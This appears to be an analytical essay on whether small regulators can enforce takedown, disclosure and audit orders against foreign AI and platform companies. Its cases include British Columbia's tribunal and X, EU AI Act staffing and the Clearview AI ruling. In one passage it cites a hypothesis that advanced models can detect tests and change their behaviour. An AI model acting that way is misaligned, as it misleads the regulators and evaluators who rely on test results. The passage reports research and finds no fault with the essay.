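# How small regulators enforce orders against global AI and platform companies

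## What it means for a small regulator to enforce an order

Small regulators are public bodies of states, provinces, cities and small countries that have legal authority over far larger companies, most of them based abroad. They order these companies to remove material, report information or open a system to inspection. Whether these orders change what the companies do is disputed.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, a Canadian province, is one small regulator. It mostly settles everyday disputes over modest sums, but under the province's Intimate Images Protection Act it can also order a platform to remove an intimate image that someone shared without consent. A US state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, is a stronger regulator who can sue a company under state consumer law and can usually demand documents before suing. The Cayman Islands have far fewer resources.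 Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* describes a jurisdiction of 89,000 people with a small civil service, no dedicated AI regulator, and a plan to equip existing bodies for the work, including the Ombudsman, who also supervises data protection. All of these regulators face providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system or run a platform and offer it to users, such as X Corp., OpenAI or Google.

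Here, "small" describes a regulator's position relative to the company it is regulating more than the size of its staff. The competition lawyer Michal Gal uses a stricter definition in *Merger Policy for Small and Micro Jurisdictions* (2012), which counts an economy as small if it can support only a few competitors in most of its industries, and lists New Zealand, Malta, Singapore and Israel. Italy would not qualify, but its data protection authority has ended up in much the same position when the company it faced had nothing to lose in Italy. Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, as *AI regulation* summarises it, separates the contest among governments over whose rules prevail from each government's struggle to enforce its own law against technology companies. Small regulators mostly stay out of the contest among governments, but they still have to enforce their own law.

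### Three kinds of order

A takedown order requires a company to remove material or to stop a system from producing or showing it. A disclosure order requires a company to report specified information, and it can be a notice to one company or a statute that covers many. An audit order requires a company to let the regulator or an independent party test or inspect a system.

Orders differ in how easily an outsider can tell whether the company obeyed. Anyone with an account can check whether a post has been removed. A disclosure is harder to check because the regulator does not already have the information it asked for. An audit could settle the doubt, but the regulator would need people who know how to run one and access that the company controls.

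### One order, from complaint to payment

Suppose a province of a million people has a privacy commissioner with a handful of staff. A foreign provider offers an image generator there but has no local office, employees or bank account. In March a resident discovers that anyone who types her name into the generator gets sexual images that look like her. *Re X Corp* (2025) describes the same stages in a real case, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's dealings with X.

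The commissioner first needs somebody to notice the problem. Here the resident notices it and complains. Without her, the office would have to try names at random, because a generator shows its output to one user at a time and leaves no public post to find. In British Columbia, the applicant, whom the tribunal calls TR, did this work herself, without a lawyer. She kept watching X and reporting new copies for months after the tribunal made its order.

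In the investigation, the commissioner's staff must prove the complaint by reproducing the images and recording the prompts, the date and the version of the model, which the provider may replace next week. TR lost part of her case because some of her links to posts had gone dead and she had no screenshots of them, so the tribunal could not tell what the posts had shown. To learn how many other people received such images, the commissioner has to ask the company, which requires a disclosure order in the middle of a takedown case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a regulator normally establishes jurisdiction before it compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces, but it may need the disclosure to establish jurisdiction. That paper is about AI systems that companies use only internally. A regulator can see far more of a public image generator, but it still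 cannot see the logs.

Next the commissioner writes the order. The commissioner needs a legal power that covers the wording, and enough technical knowledge to choose wording that the company can carry out and the office can check. "Delete the image" works for a post, but the generator may hold no stored image to delete, so the order has to cover the system's behaviour. It requires that, within fourteen days, the system stop producing sexual images of this person, whether the user supplies her name or her photograph.

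The commissioner must then serve the order, which means formally delivering it to the company. She needs an address and a method of delivery that the law recognises, and later has to prove the date. TR said that she gave X the order on 2 April 2025, but the tribunal could find only that X had it by 14 April. She applied for a penalty on 8 April and X's response arrived on 16 July, a delay that the tribunal attributed to her difficulties in serving the company. X had no legal duty to accept service through its online portal.

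The company can now obey the order, ignore it or contest it. For court review, the commissioner needs lawyers and a record that will stand up, and must show that a province may bind a foreign company at all (its prescriptive jurisdiction). Problems at this stage can surface late. The British Columbia tribunal had no power to decide constitutional arguments, so in September 2025 it presumed that its statute was valid and penalised X. *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026, about twenty months after the original order, the same tribunal ruled that it could not penalise X for not deleting the image. X had persuaded the tribunal that the provincial law could not support an order to delete, according to *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026).

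If the order stands and the company still disobeys, the commissioner can impose a penalty, but the office must prove the breach and how long it lasted. The statutory maximum must also be large enough for the company to notice. British Columbia's regulation allows penalties against an organisation of up to C$5,000 a day, capped at C$100,000 per penalty order. At the maximum daily rate, a company reaches the cap in twenty days, and any further penalty requires a new application. The tribunal counted 92 days against X and imposed the full C$100,000, the penalty covered in Global News' *B.C. ruling reverses $100K penalty issued to X*.

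The last step is collecting the penalty, which is a debt. A company with no money in the province can leave it unpaid unless a court elsewhere agrees to enforce it. The 2025 decision required X to pay the province's Minister of Finance by cheque or money order, a procedure that depends on the company being willing to pay.

The commissioner's legal procedure ends with the financial penalty. *Really responsive regulation* (2007), a paper on theories of enforcement, lists five tasks for a regulator: detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing whether it worked and modifying it. The procedure doesn't cover the last two. To check whether the order worked, somebody would have to type the resident's name into the generator again after the deadline, and again after the next model release. An audit order could give that job to an independent tester.

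### Formal and substantive compliance

A company complies formally when it does what the text of an order requires, and substantively when it ends or reduces the harm that led the regulator to make the order. The provider in the invented case could add a filter that refuses the resident's exact name and report that it has complied, even though its generator still produces the images when a user misspells her name by one letter. A company may also comply substantively but not formally, by fixing the problem promptly but missing every reporting deadline.

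Studies of corporate compliance give some reason to expect the first kind of gap. US law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that such structures reduce the prohibited conduct. Foley's *By Other Means* draws on research showing that organisations that abide by a law can still use its ambiguous language to write policies that serve their own aims. Neither work is about platforms or AI, but both suggest that vague orders achieve less than they appear to, and a regulator short of technical staff will find it hard to write precise ones.

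People also disagree about which harm to measure. X blocked the posts containing TR's image for users in Canada but left them visible elsewhere, a practice known as geoblocking, and argued that this was all a province could require. In 2025 the tribunal member gave X little credit for the block, since most of the world could still see the image, Canadians could get round the block with a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), and TR had to live with knowing both. In 2026 the tribunal applied a different legal standard to the same kind of conduct and decided that blocking the image in Canada reasonably addressed its unlawful distribution.

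### Four tests

Enforcement of an order is meaningful to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The order survives legal challenge.
2. The company obeys its text.
3. The harm falls in time to matter.
4. The regulator can afford to do it again.

An order can pass any of these tests and fail the others. The misspelled-name filter might pass the second and fail the third. A high-profile case that takes up an office's whole year might pass the first three and fail the fourth, and other providers would be right to worry less about enforcement as a result.

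The third test has no fixed pass mark. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, points out that some laws work well enough with modest compliance, while others need it to be nearly perfect. Copyright law works if holders sell enough copies to make creating worthwhile, but censorship fails if millions of people get round the block. Similarly, a disclosure law may be useful if most providers file most of what it requires, whereas a woman whose image is circulating needs almost complete removal. Kerr adds that measurements of success online are accurate only for the near term, because both sides keep changing their technology. That seems even more true of a generator that its provider retrains several times a year.

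On the fourth test, Gal observes that even if a merger review costs about the same everywhere, it takes a larger share of a small authority's resources and leaves less for other work. The same is probably true of orders against providers. A regulator's formal powers are a poor guide to its enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, technical knowledge and access to evidence that let it use those powers. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, found the highest average scores for formal powers in its Asia-Pacific and African groups, but its most detailed enforcement cases came from places that publish a lot, chiefly Singapore and the European Commission.

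Publication bias affects all the evidence on this subject. The British Columbia tribunal, for example, does not normally publish its intimate-image decisions. It published the one against X mainly because it was the tribunal's first penalty against an internet intermediary.

### The sceptical argument

Doubts about small regulators go back to the early web, when *Law And Borders* held that the global network was destroying the link between geography and the power of local governments to control what people do online. The present-day version is less sweeping and harder to dismiss. It has four premises:

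1. Small regulators cannot find violations, or cannot prove them.
2. Their law does not reach the company.
3. They cannot collect their fines.
4. They cannot credibly threaten to exclude the company from their market.

Therefore their orders bind only companies that choose to obey.

Sceptics can support the first premise by citing Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) quotes him as saying that large companies move easily across borders, while enforcement is split among many small, under-resourced bodies, each confined to its own sector and territory.

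*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) combines the second and third premises in the example of Tobago, which can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, though the law's effective scope depends on Tobago's ability to enforce it. Goldsmith says a country can enforce its law if the person has a presence or assets in its territory, if a foreign court will enforce the judgment, or if another country will extradite the person. Where all three are missing, regulators themselves sound like sceptics. Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority told a 2025 conference that the authority had never collected its €20 million fine against Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, and that the company had never answered its notices, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot developer, did answer the same authority, but said that European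 data protection law did not apply to it.

The fourth premise is about bargaining. Gal thinks that big foreign firms seldom have reason to believe a small economy's threat to block their deal, even if the deal would hurt that economy badly. Paas-Mohando (2014), in *Extraterritorial Merger Control Enforcement in Small Economies*, explains why. A company will leave a small market if it loses less by leaving than it gains elsewhere from the conduct at issue. Its departure may hurt local consumers more than the conduct did, so the regulator does not want to carry out the threat, and the company knows this. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Israel's competition authority had concerns about the ice-cream market but settled for conditions on distribution, because blocking the deal carried a serious risk that the companies would stop selling in Israel.

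A rough inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *c* be the cost of obeying, *F* the fine, *p* the chance that the company ever has to pay it, *V* the profit it makes in the regulator's market, and *q* the chance that the regulator would really shut it out. A company that cares only about money obeys when

*c* < *pF* + *qV*

If any one of the first three premises holds, *p* falls towards zero. If the fourth holds, so does *q*, and *V* is small in a small market anyway. The right-hand side is then close to zero, so the company obeys only when obeying is nearly free or when it has its own reasons to.

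### The opposing view

The opposing view is that a company that wants to operate in a market must obey its rules, however small the regulator. Its defenders can accept the inequality but dispute the numbers. Suppose the fine is $100,000 and the provincial market is worth $1 million in profit. A company that would have to retrain a model for $2 million will refuse even if it is certain to be fined and shut out. But if it can comply by adding a $20,000 filter, a one-in-four chance of paying the fine is enough to make it do so. On this view, most orders are cheap to obey, and a business that plans to stay in a market for years will not resist them.

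They also have an answer to each premise. Victims and competitors find violations at no cost to the regulator. Goldsmith's Tobago passage comes from an article against the internet sceptics of the 1990s, in which he argued that a state may regulate the local effects of conduct abroad. On collection, Kerr notes that businesses are easier to find than individuals and more likely to be able to pay. A provider that sells advertising or subscriptions in a country often has an office, a bank account or customers' payments within reach of its courts. On exclusion, the inequality leaves out reputation. Paas-Mohando quotes practitioners who call small economies "overly paranoid" about enforcement, because large companies do not want anyone, anywhere, to find them in breach of a regulatory requirement. Her own experience mostly supports this for the duty to notify a merger, though she expects truly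 problematic cases to go differently.

There are good anecdotes for and against the view that governments can control the internet. A book by Goldsmith and Tim Wu told nine stories to show how they do, and Kerr's review replied with nine in which law had failed, from spam to online gambling.

With AI systems, enforcement may also depend on whether the order is against a developer or a deployer. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, distinguish the developers of large models, who are based in a few countries, from deployers, the many businesses that adapt those models for local customers. They think small jurisdictions have a real chance of enforcing their rules against deployers, who are within reach and have less market power. They expect only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" to be able to enforce rules against developers abroad on their own.

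## Staff, money and technical knowledge

A regulator that can reach a company, or one of its local deployers, still needs legal power, enforcement capacity and political will to investigate it. Political will means that the regulator and its government are ready to take the company on. A regulator can have one of these three without the others.

In August 2026 Denmark had inspectors at work but had not passed all the legislation needed to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act takes effect in stages, and member states choose the authorities that enforce most of it. In a statute published by Retsinformation, the official legal database, Denmark chose its digital agency, its data protection authority and its court administration. But according to a paper from the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the statute covers only the parts of the Act that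 applied from February and August 2025. A wider bill lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. The Act's transparency rules, which require labels on deepfakes, therefore began to apply on 2 August with no Danish authority to enforce them. Citizens who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A month later the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections, which concerned uses of AI that the Act bans.

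The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom described the reverse problem to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, they thought existing law largely covered discrimination by AI systems, but said they lacked the resources to enforce it and so mostly reacted to problems after the event. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its statutory duties. She called this equivalent to a 35% cut. At that rate, the commission would need about £26 million to match its 2012 spending power.

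Regulators who want more money have a reason to blame a shortage of it, and the same hearing also revealed gaps in their powers. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance, and Ofcom has no power over lawful misinformation unless it harms children. Committee members were interested in a dedicated AI regulator, but the witnesses preferred a body to coordinate existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for AI.

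Governments can lack the will to enforce even when they have the money. Riley (2025), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, who said that most member states were "almost broke". He also said that governments were investing heavily in AI companies, "and you don't want to enforce against that".

### What the budgets cover

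Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online harms, is among the better-funded bodies of its kind. The 2023 federal budget raised its core funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. In 2020, voters in California, a state of 39 million people, created a privacy agency and guaranteed it US$10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a budget of about €28 million in 2024. That is roughly €5 for each person in Ireland, but the commission also handles cases for the rest of the EU against companies with European headquarters in Dublin. Across the whole EU, the budget comes to about six cents per person. Meta, one of those companies, had revenue of about $164 billion that year, so it took in the commission's annual budget in under two hours.

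Budget totals don't show how many of a regulator's employees could test an AI model. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* coded 409 laws and policies but has no consistent data on regulators' staffing, funding, expertise or caseloads, and it proposes to start collecting this data for the 2027 update. It found almost no correlation between the strength of countries' formal powers and a World Bank measure of government effectiveness (*r* ≈ −0.03, where 0 means none), so countries with strong formal powers seem about as likely to have a weak administration as a strong one.

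### The duty to fund AI authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. These must include enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. States must report on these resources to the European Commission every two years. But the article sets no minimum number of staff, so a government could claim to comply with only two experts.

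Each state needs a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that certify some of these systems. States had to name both by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had done so, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither.

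Seven of the nine states that had finished were small: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. None has much more than six million people. France, Germany, Poland and Spain had not finished. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

Other counts differ. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight states on the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and with other governments. Three of the eight entries on the Commission's page, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still awaited a final national decision. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were not on the list, though the institute counted all four as finished. Denmark had finished for only part of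 the Act, as its deepfake gap shows.

The Commission can hold a state to account for failing to name an authority, but naming one costs little compared with staffing it. Ireland named fifteen existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, which The Irish Times (2026) described as a distributed model. A good argument for this model is that a regulator that already knows an industry can judge how a company there uses AI. But if each of the fifteen needs an AI engineer, Ireland has to find fifteen engineers or get the bodies to share. It planned a National AI Office to coordinate the bodies. Cyprus instead gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications.

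Nine Irish bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children, were also due to gain powers under the Act in August 2026 to protect fundamental rights. In 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked them how ready they were. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources, and the government had told some that they would get none, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). The council campaigns on these issues. It did its survey a year before the powers were due, so the position may have improved since.

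The authorities have to help companies as well as police them. Member states must set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that financial regulators' sandboxes took a lot of resources and directly helped only the few firms that took part. Staff may learn about the technology by supervising these tests, but the work takes time they could spend on investigations.

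Authorities have more time than lawmakers first planned. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In May 2025 Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build up their capacity, which would put them roughly on schedule if governments pay for it.

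### What the company knows

Money and staff are easier to measure than the information gap between the regulator and the company. In the earlier hypothetical example, a resident of the privacy commissioner's jurisdiction found that an image generator would make sexual images of her.

The resident can show only what the generator produced when she typed her name. Without the company's logs, the commissioner can't tell whether the failure is rare or common, or how many victims live in the province.

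To find out why it happened, she needs the version of the model that ran that day, its filters, and any hidden instructions the company gave it. The company may have replaced that version since then.

The company may also have tested for this kind of failure before release. The results would show whether it knew of the risk, which could affect the penalty. But the commissioner doesn't know which tests it ran, so she has to ask in general terms, and the company's lawyers can interpret the request narrowly.

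A regulator can still have trouble understanding a company's records after receiving all of them. The logs use internal codes, the test reports are written for people who already know the system, and the people who can explain them all work for the company. Zenner said that authorities need experts "in order to understand what companies are telling them". Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities have a legal right to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, but that right does not provide them with staff who can interpret the material.

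How much the documents help also depends on the system. COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is one of the cases in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Its developer treats the method as a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Rost argues that some of the most advanced models, by contrast, can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even complete access to their internals and training logs doesn't solve this. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases that one person rated. This difference between systems may matter little for many of the complaints that reach a small regulator. For example, the commissioner can check whether the generator still makes the images without understanding how it works.

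Local deployers are easier for a small regulator to reach, but a shop that builds its chatbot on a foreign developer's model may cooperate and still not know why the chatbot misbehaved. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to widen this gap in knowledge between the model's developer, the firm that builds a product on the model and the business that uses the product.

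Medicines regulators avoid part of the problem because a manufacturer has to produce evidence before it can sell anything. A privacy commissioner usually starts after the harm has happened, with whatever evidence the victim saved. At the British hearing, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti made the comparison with medicines regulation in support of a dedicated AI regulator. Rost rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration's system for AI medical devices as strong, partly because companies submit evidence for review before they sell.

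### The pay gap

Engineers who can understand the documents are expensive to hire. Zenner said that states already struggling to fund their data protection agencies were losing technical staff to companies that could pay "exponentially more". In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body that pays unusually well for the public sector, advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Anthropic was offering research engineers in the United States more than $300,000, excluding any shares.

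Matching a $300,000 salary would take 3% of the $10 million that California guaranteed its privacy agency, but 30% of a $1 million budget. An office with the smaller budget would probably hire someone less experienced, train them for two years and then risk losing them to one of the companies it regulates.

The European Commission has resource problems too. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

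### How many cases fit in a year

Suppose an office has five investigators, one of whom is an engineer. Each works 43 weeks of 37.5 hours, or about 1,600 hours a year, and spends 600 of them on meetings, training and public enquiries. Together the five have 5,000 hours left for cases. The office gets 100 routine complaints a year, which take 20 hours each and use 2,000 of those hours, including 200 of the engineer's. That leaves 3,000 hours for cases that a company contests, including 800 of the engineer's.

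The hours below are assumptions for one contested case about an AI system.

| Task | All staff (hours) | Of which engineer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reproduce the output and preserve evidence | 250 | 200 |
| Demand the company's records and read them | 500 | 250 |
| Establish the legal basis and write the order | 350 | 50 |
| Answer the company's objections | 500 | 100 |
| Defend the order in court | 700 | 50 |
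| Check whether the company obeyed | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 2,400 | 700 |

Let *H* be the hours the office has for contested cases and *h* the hours each one takes. Let *T* and *t* be the same quantities for the engineer alone. The number of cases the office can finish in a year is at most

*N* = min(*H*/*h*, *T*/*t*) = min(3,000/2,400, 800/700) = min(1.25, 1.14)

In practice the office finishes one case. Four more lawyers would raise *H*/*h* to 2.9, but *T*/*t* would stay at 1.14, so it would still finish only one. Hiring only a second engineer wouldn't let it finish two either, because it would run out of legal hours.

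The company has some control over these numbers. If it files another expert report that takes the engineer 150 hours to answer, *t* rises to 850 and the office finishes no contested case that year. The company might think the report worth filing even if it cost several times what the office spends on answering it.

Bringing only one case a year also weakens deterrence. If twenty providers are breaking the rule and the office picks one at random, each has a one-in-twenty chance of facing a case that year. This makes *p*, the chance that a company ever pays a fine in the inequality in section 1, very low even without problems of jurisdiction or collection.

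Workloads vary greatly with the kind of order. The European Commission, with far more staff than this office, took almost two years to reach its first penalty decision against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* records that in that time the Commission also issued further demands for information, required X to preserve internal documents and sought access to its data interfaces. Singapore's government, by contrast, had used its law against online falsehoods in 92 cases by July 2026, mostly to require a correction notice. A regulator that issues only simple orders can issue many more of them, but a correction notice would not fix a faulty model.

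### Whether headcount matters

Staff and budget figures may understate what small regulators can do, because they don't have to watch every company. They can pick one strong case and make an example of the provider. Other people can find violations for them, as TR did in British Columbia. The European Commission expects complaints to be an essential part of enforcing the AI Act. Outside researchers can test public products, and a whistleblower can tell a regulator which document to ask for.

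If a researcher gave the invented office complete, reproducible evidence and a whistleblower identified the right records, the office might save all of the work in the table's first row and half of the work on records. A case would then take 1,900 hours, 375 of them the engineer's. The engineer could support two cases a year, but the office as a whole would have hours for only about one and a half, and would need one more lawyer to finish the second. Outside help is therefore worth most to an office that is short of engineers, though it does not shorten the court case.

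So headcount is a poor measure, but a small office still needs technical staff. Someone has to judge whether the researcher's test was sound, since the company's experts will attack it. Also, people complain about harm that they can see. A woman who finds a sexual image of herself knows that something is wrong, but a job applicant whom a screening system has wrongly rejected may just think that someone else was better. An office that waits for complaints will tend to miss cases like the applicant's, which may be common. Making an example of one provider also works only if the others believe that they could be next.

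A regulator's headcount is less useful to know than how many contested cases it can run at once and how many of its staff could challenge a company's technical evidence.

### Telling lack of capacity from lack of will

When a regulator issues few orders, it can be hard to tell whether it is unable or unwilling to act. Policing in South Korea shows the difficulty. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that South Korean police made about 16 arrests from 793 reported deepfake sex crimes over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, they received 812 reports and caught 387 suspects. Lawmakers widened the offence only in September 2024, so new legal powers explain little of the rise. But the police also set up a dedicated task force that year amid growing public concern, and a task force brings both extra staff and an instruction to prioritise the crime.

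Better evidence would come from a regulator whose budget rose while its leaders and its government's policy stayed the same. If it then opened more cases against large companies, a lack of capacity had probably been holding it back. Case files could also help show whether a regulator is overloaded or unwilling. In an overloaded office, cases would likely sit open for months, waiting for an engineer or a lawyer. An unwilling office might close complaints that came with good evidence, or pursue local firms over conduct that it tolerates from foreign ones. It might also avoid steps that take little staff time, such as writing to a provider to ask what its filter blocks. That letter takes a few hours, so a small budget wouldn't easily explain why a regulator with a solid complaint never writes one.

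Governments decide how much capacity a regulator has. The Irish government chose to limit capacity when it told some bodies that they would get no extra money, whatever those bodies wanted to do. Such choices are not necessarily made to protect AI companies. The budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has been frozen since 2012, long before chatbots were a government concern. Hungary is a harder case because it made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, which the AI Act requires to act independently and impartially. If Hungary issues few orders against AI companies, staff numbers alone won't explain it, because a government minister decides whether to issue them.

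## When a small jurisdiction's law reaches a foreign company

A regulator with money, engineers and a willing government still needs a law that binds the company. When the company is abroad, lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make a law that binds a person or company. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against that person or company. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel obedience in a given place, for example by seizing assets there.

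Courts can be strict about which company they have power over. *Connections Matter* (2026), a note by the law firm Blakes, describes a class action in British Columbia against several Airbnb companies. The province's Court of Appeal let the claim against Airbnb, Inc. proceed because that company had made contracts with guests in the province. It dismissed the claim against Airbnb Canada Inc., which had only done marketing there for the other companies. That could cause problems for a regulator dealing with an AI provider, since the local subsidiary may have the bank account while its foreign parent trains and runs the model.

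British Columbia has prescriptive and adjudicative jurisdiction over Clearview AI, the US facial recognition company that ignored Italy's fine, but it seems to lack enforcement jurisdiction. The province's privacy law applies to Clearview, and provincial courts have heard the dispute, which Clearview brought to them. But the province's privacy commissioner wants Clearview to delete photographs, and British Columbia officials have no authority to enter a data centre in another country and erase them. The case included no evidence of where Clearview's servers are, and Clearview says it has no clients left in Canada.

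### The investigation and the order

Clearview's software copies photographs of faces from public web pages, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and measures each face to produce a numerical code. When a client, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph, the software returns any stored pictures with a matching code, along with links to the pages they came from. Clearview keeps the pictures indefinitely. It had more than three billion by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023, according to Justice Iyer's ruling for a unanimous Court of Appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

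In early 2020 the media reported that Clearview was marketing its service in Canada, and the privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta, Québec and Canada opened a joint investigation. Clearview had been serving the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, but stopped after the investigation began, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. By July 2020 it had also stopped marketing in British Columbia.

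Clearview's main defence was that the photographs were already public. British Columbia's law lets a company use some "publicly available" personal information without consent, but the regulation gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. The commissioners thought social media was different, because its content keeps changing and users have some control over it. They also found that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the pictures. People had posted them to socialise or network, but Clearview was using them to sell a police tool. The database included children, and most of the people in it would never have anything to do with a crime. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had sent Clearview letters demanding it stop.

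The commissioners reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting the faces of people in Canada and delete the ones it had. Clearview confirmed that it had left the market, but called the other recommendations unjustified and impossible to carry out. The federal commissioner had no power to issue binding orders, so it fell to the three provinces to make them. BLG's *Beyond BC*, another law firm's analysis, presents British Columbia's order as a response to Clearview's refusal. The order, from December 2021, has three terms:

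- Clearview may not offer its service to clients in British Columbia.
- It must make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing facial images and codes from individuals in the province without their consent.
- It must make best efforts to delete the ones it already has.

### A real and substantial connection

Clearview asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order and lost in December 2024. It lost again in the Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026, more than four years after the commissioner made the order.

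Under Canada's constitution, a province can regulate an outside company only if the company's activities have a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Courts consider the relationship among the province, the company and the subject of the law, as well as fairness to the company and comity, which is restraint about intruding on another government's authority. The company may have a stronger connection to another place, so several governments can have a sufficient connection to the same conduct.

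Iyer considered the periods before and after July 2020 separately. Clearview accepted that marketing its service in British Columbia had created a sufficient connection at the time, but argued that the connection ended when Clearview left the province. Otherwise, it said, a company that had once offered a free trial there would be subject to British Columbia's law forever.

The court disagreed, because a regulator can make an order about future conduct on the basis of past wrongdoing. It relied on *Sharp*, a 2023 Supreme Court of Canada decision in which Québec's securities regulator was seeking five-year bans against people outside the province who no longer did business there. They had allegedly taken part in a scheme between 2011 and 2013 to push up a share price and sell the shares to Québec investors.

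If leaving ended jurisdiction, a company could withdraw as soon as an investigation looked dangerous and return when it was over. Iyer thought the timing suggested that Clearview had left because of the investigation, and noted that, on the record before the commissioner, its withdrawal was temporary. Because the withdrawal was temporary, the ban on offering the service was also reasonable, even though Clearview had already stopped offering it.

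The period after July 2020 was harder because Clearview no longer had a market in the province. Clearview relied on a 2004 case about music downloads, in which the Supreme Court of Canada considered the locations of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the end user. Iyer gave these factors less weight than the 2004 court had, because people can now upload and download from anywhere with a connection and some servers are virtual.

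A more useful precedent was *Google v. Equustek*. Equustek Solutions had sued a group of defendants in British Columbia, alleging that they used Google's search engine to pass off Equustek's products as their own. In 2014 a judge ordered Google, which was not a party to the lawsuit, to remove the defendants' websites from its results. Google objected that it was not present in Canada. It had no offices, servers or resident staff in British Columbia, but it sold advertising to clients there. It had also kept advertising the defendants' products until the hearing, though it said this was inadvertent.

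When Google appealed, British Columbia's Court of Appeal added a reason for jurisdiction that did not depend on advertising. Google's crawler, the software that reads web pages for its search engine, was gathering information in the province, and this was a key part of its business. Google lost again at the Supreme Court of Canada in 2017, where it did not contest jurisdiction and argued only against the order's worldwide reach.

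Clearview's crawler did much the same thing as Google's, but Google was also selling something in the province. *Clearview* goes further because a company can now fall under British Columbia's privacy law for collecting information from the province, even if it sells nothing there.

### Why inability to exclude the province hurt Clearview

Clearview argued that any contact with British Columbia was incidental because its crawler worked regardless of location and could not leave the province out. The court reasoned that Clearview's business depends on collecting faces from all over the world, and if it cannot do that without also collecting them from British Columbia, then its access to the province is essential to the business.

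Calling access to the province "essential" overstates its importance to Clearview. The province has under 0.1% of the world's population, and Clearview could lose every face from it without a client in Florida noticing. Access is essential only because Clearview can't run its crawler without it. The better argument is probably that a company shouldn't escape a law by building a system that can't comply with it. On that view, a company that says it can't exclude a province has chosen a design that brings it under the province's law, and one that says it can will have to explain why it hasn't.

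Iyer also relied on the importance of privacy, which Canadian courts treat as a quasi-constitutional right. Iyer reasoned that if the law did not apply to Clearview, any company that collected personal information through a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy laws. "Immune" is too strong, since the company's home government could still regulate it, but that would be little help to people in British Columbia if that government allowed the practice.

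### Best efforts, and what Clearview did for Illinois

Clearview also argued that "best efforts" was too vague to enforce because the commissioner had not said which steps would be enough. It said it was unclear who counted as an "individual" in British Columbia, as opposed to a resident.

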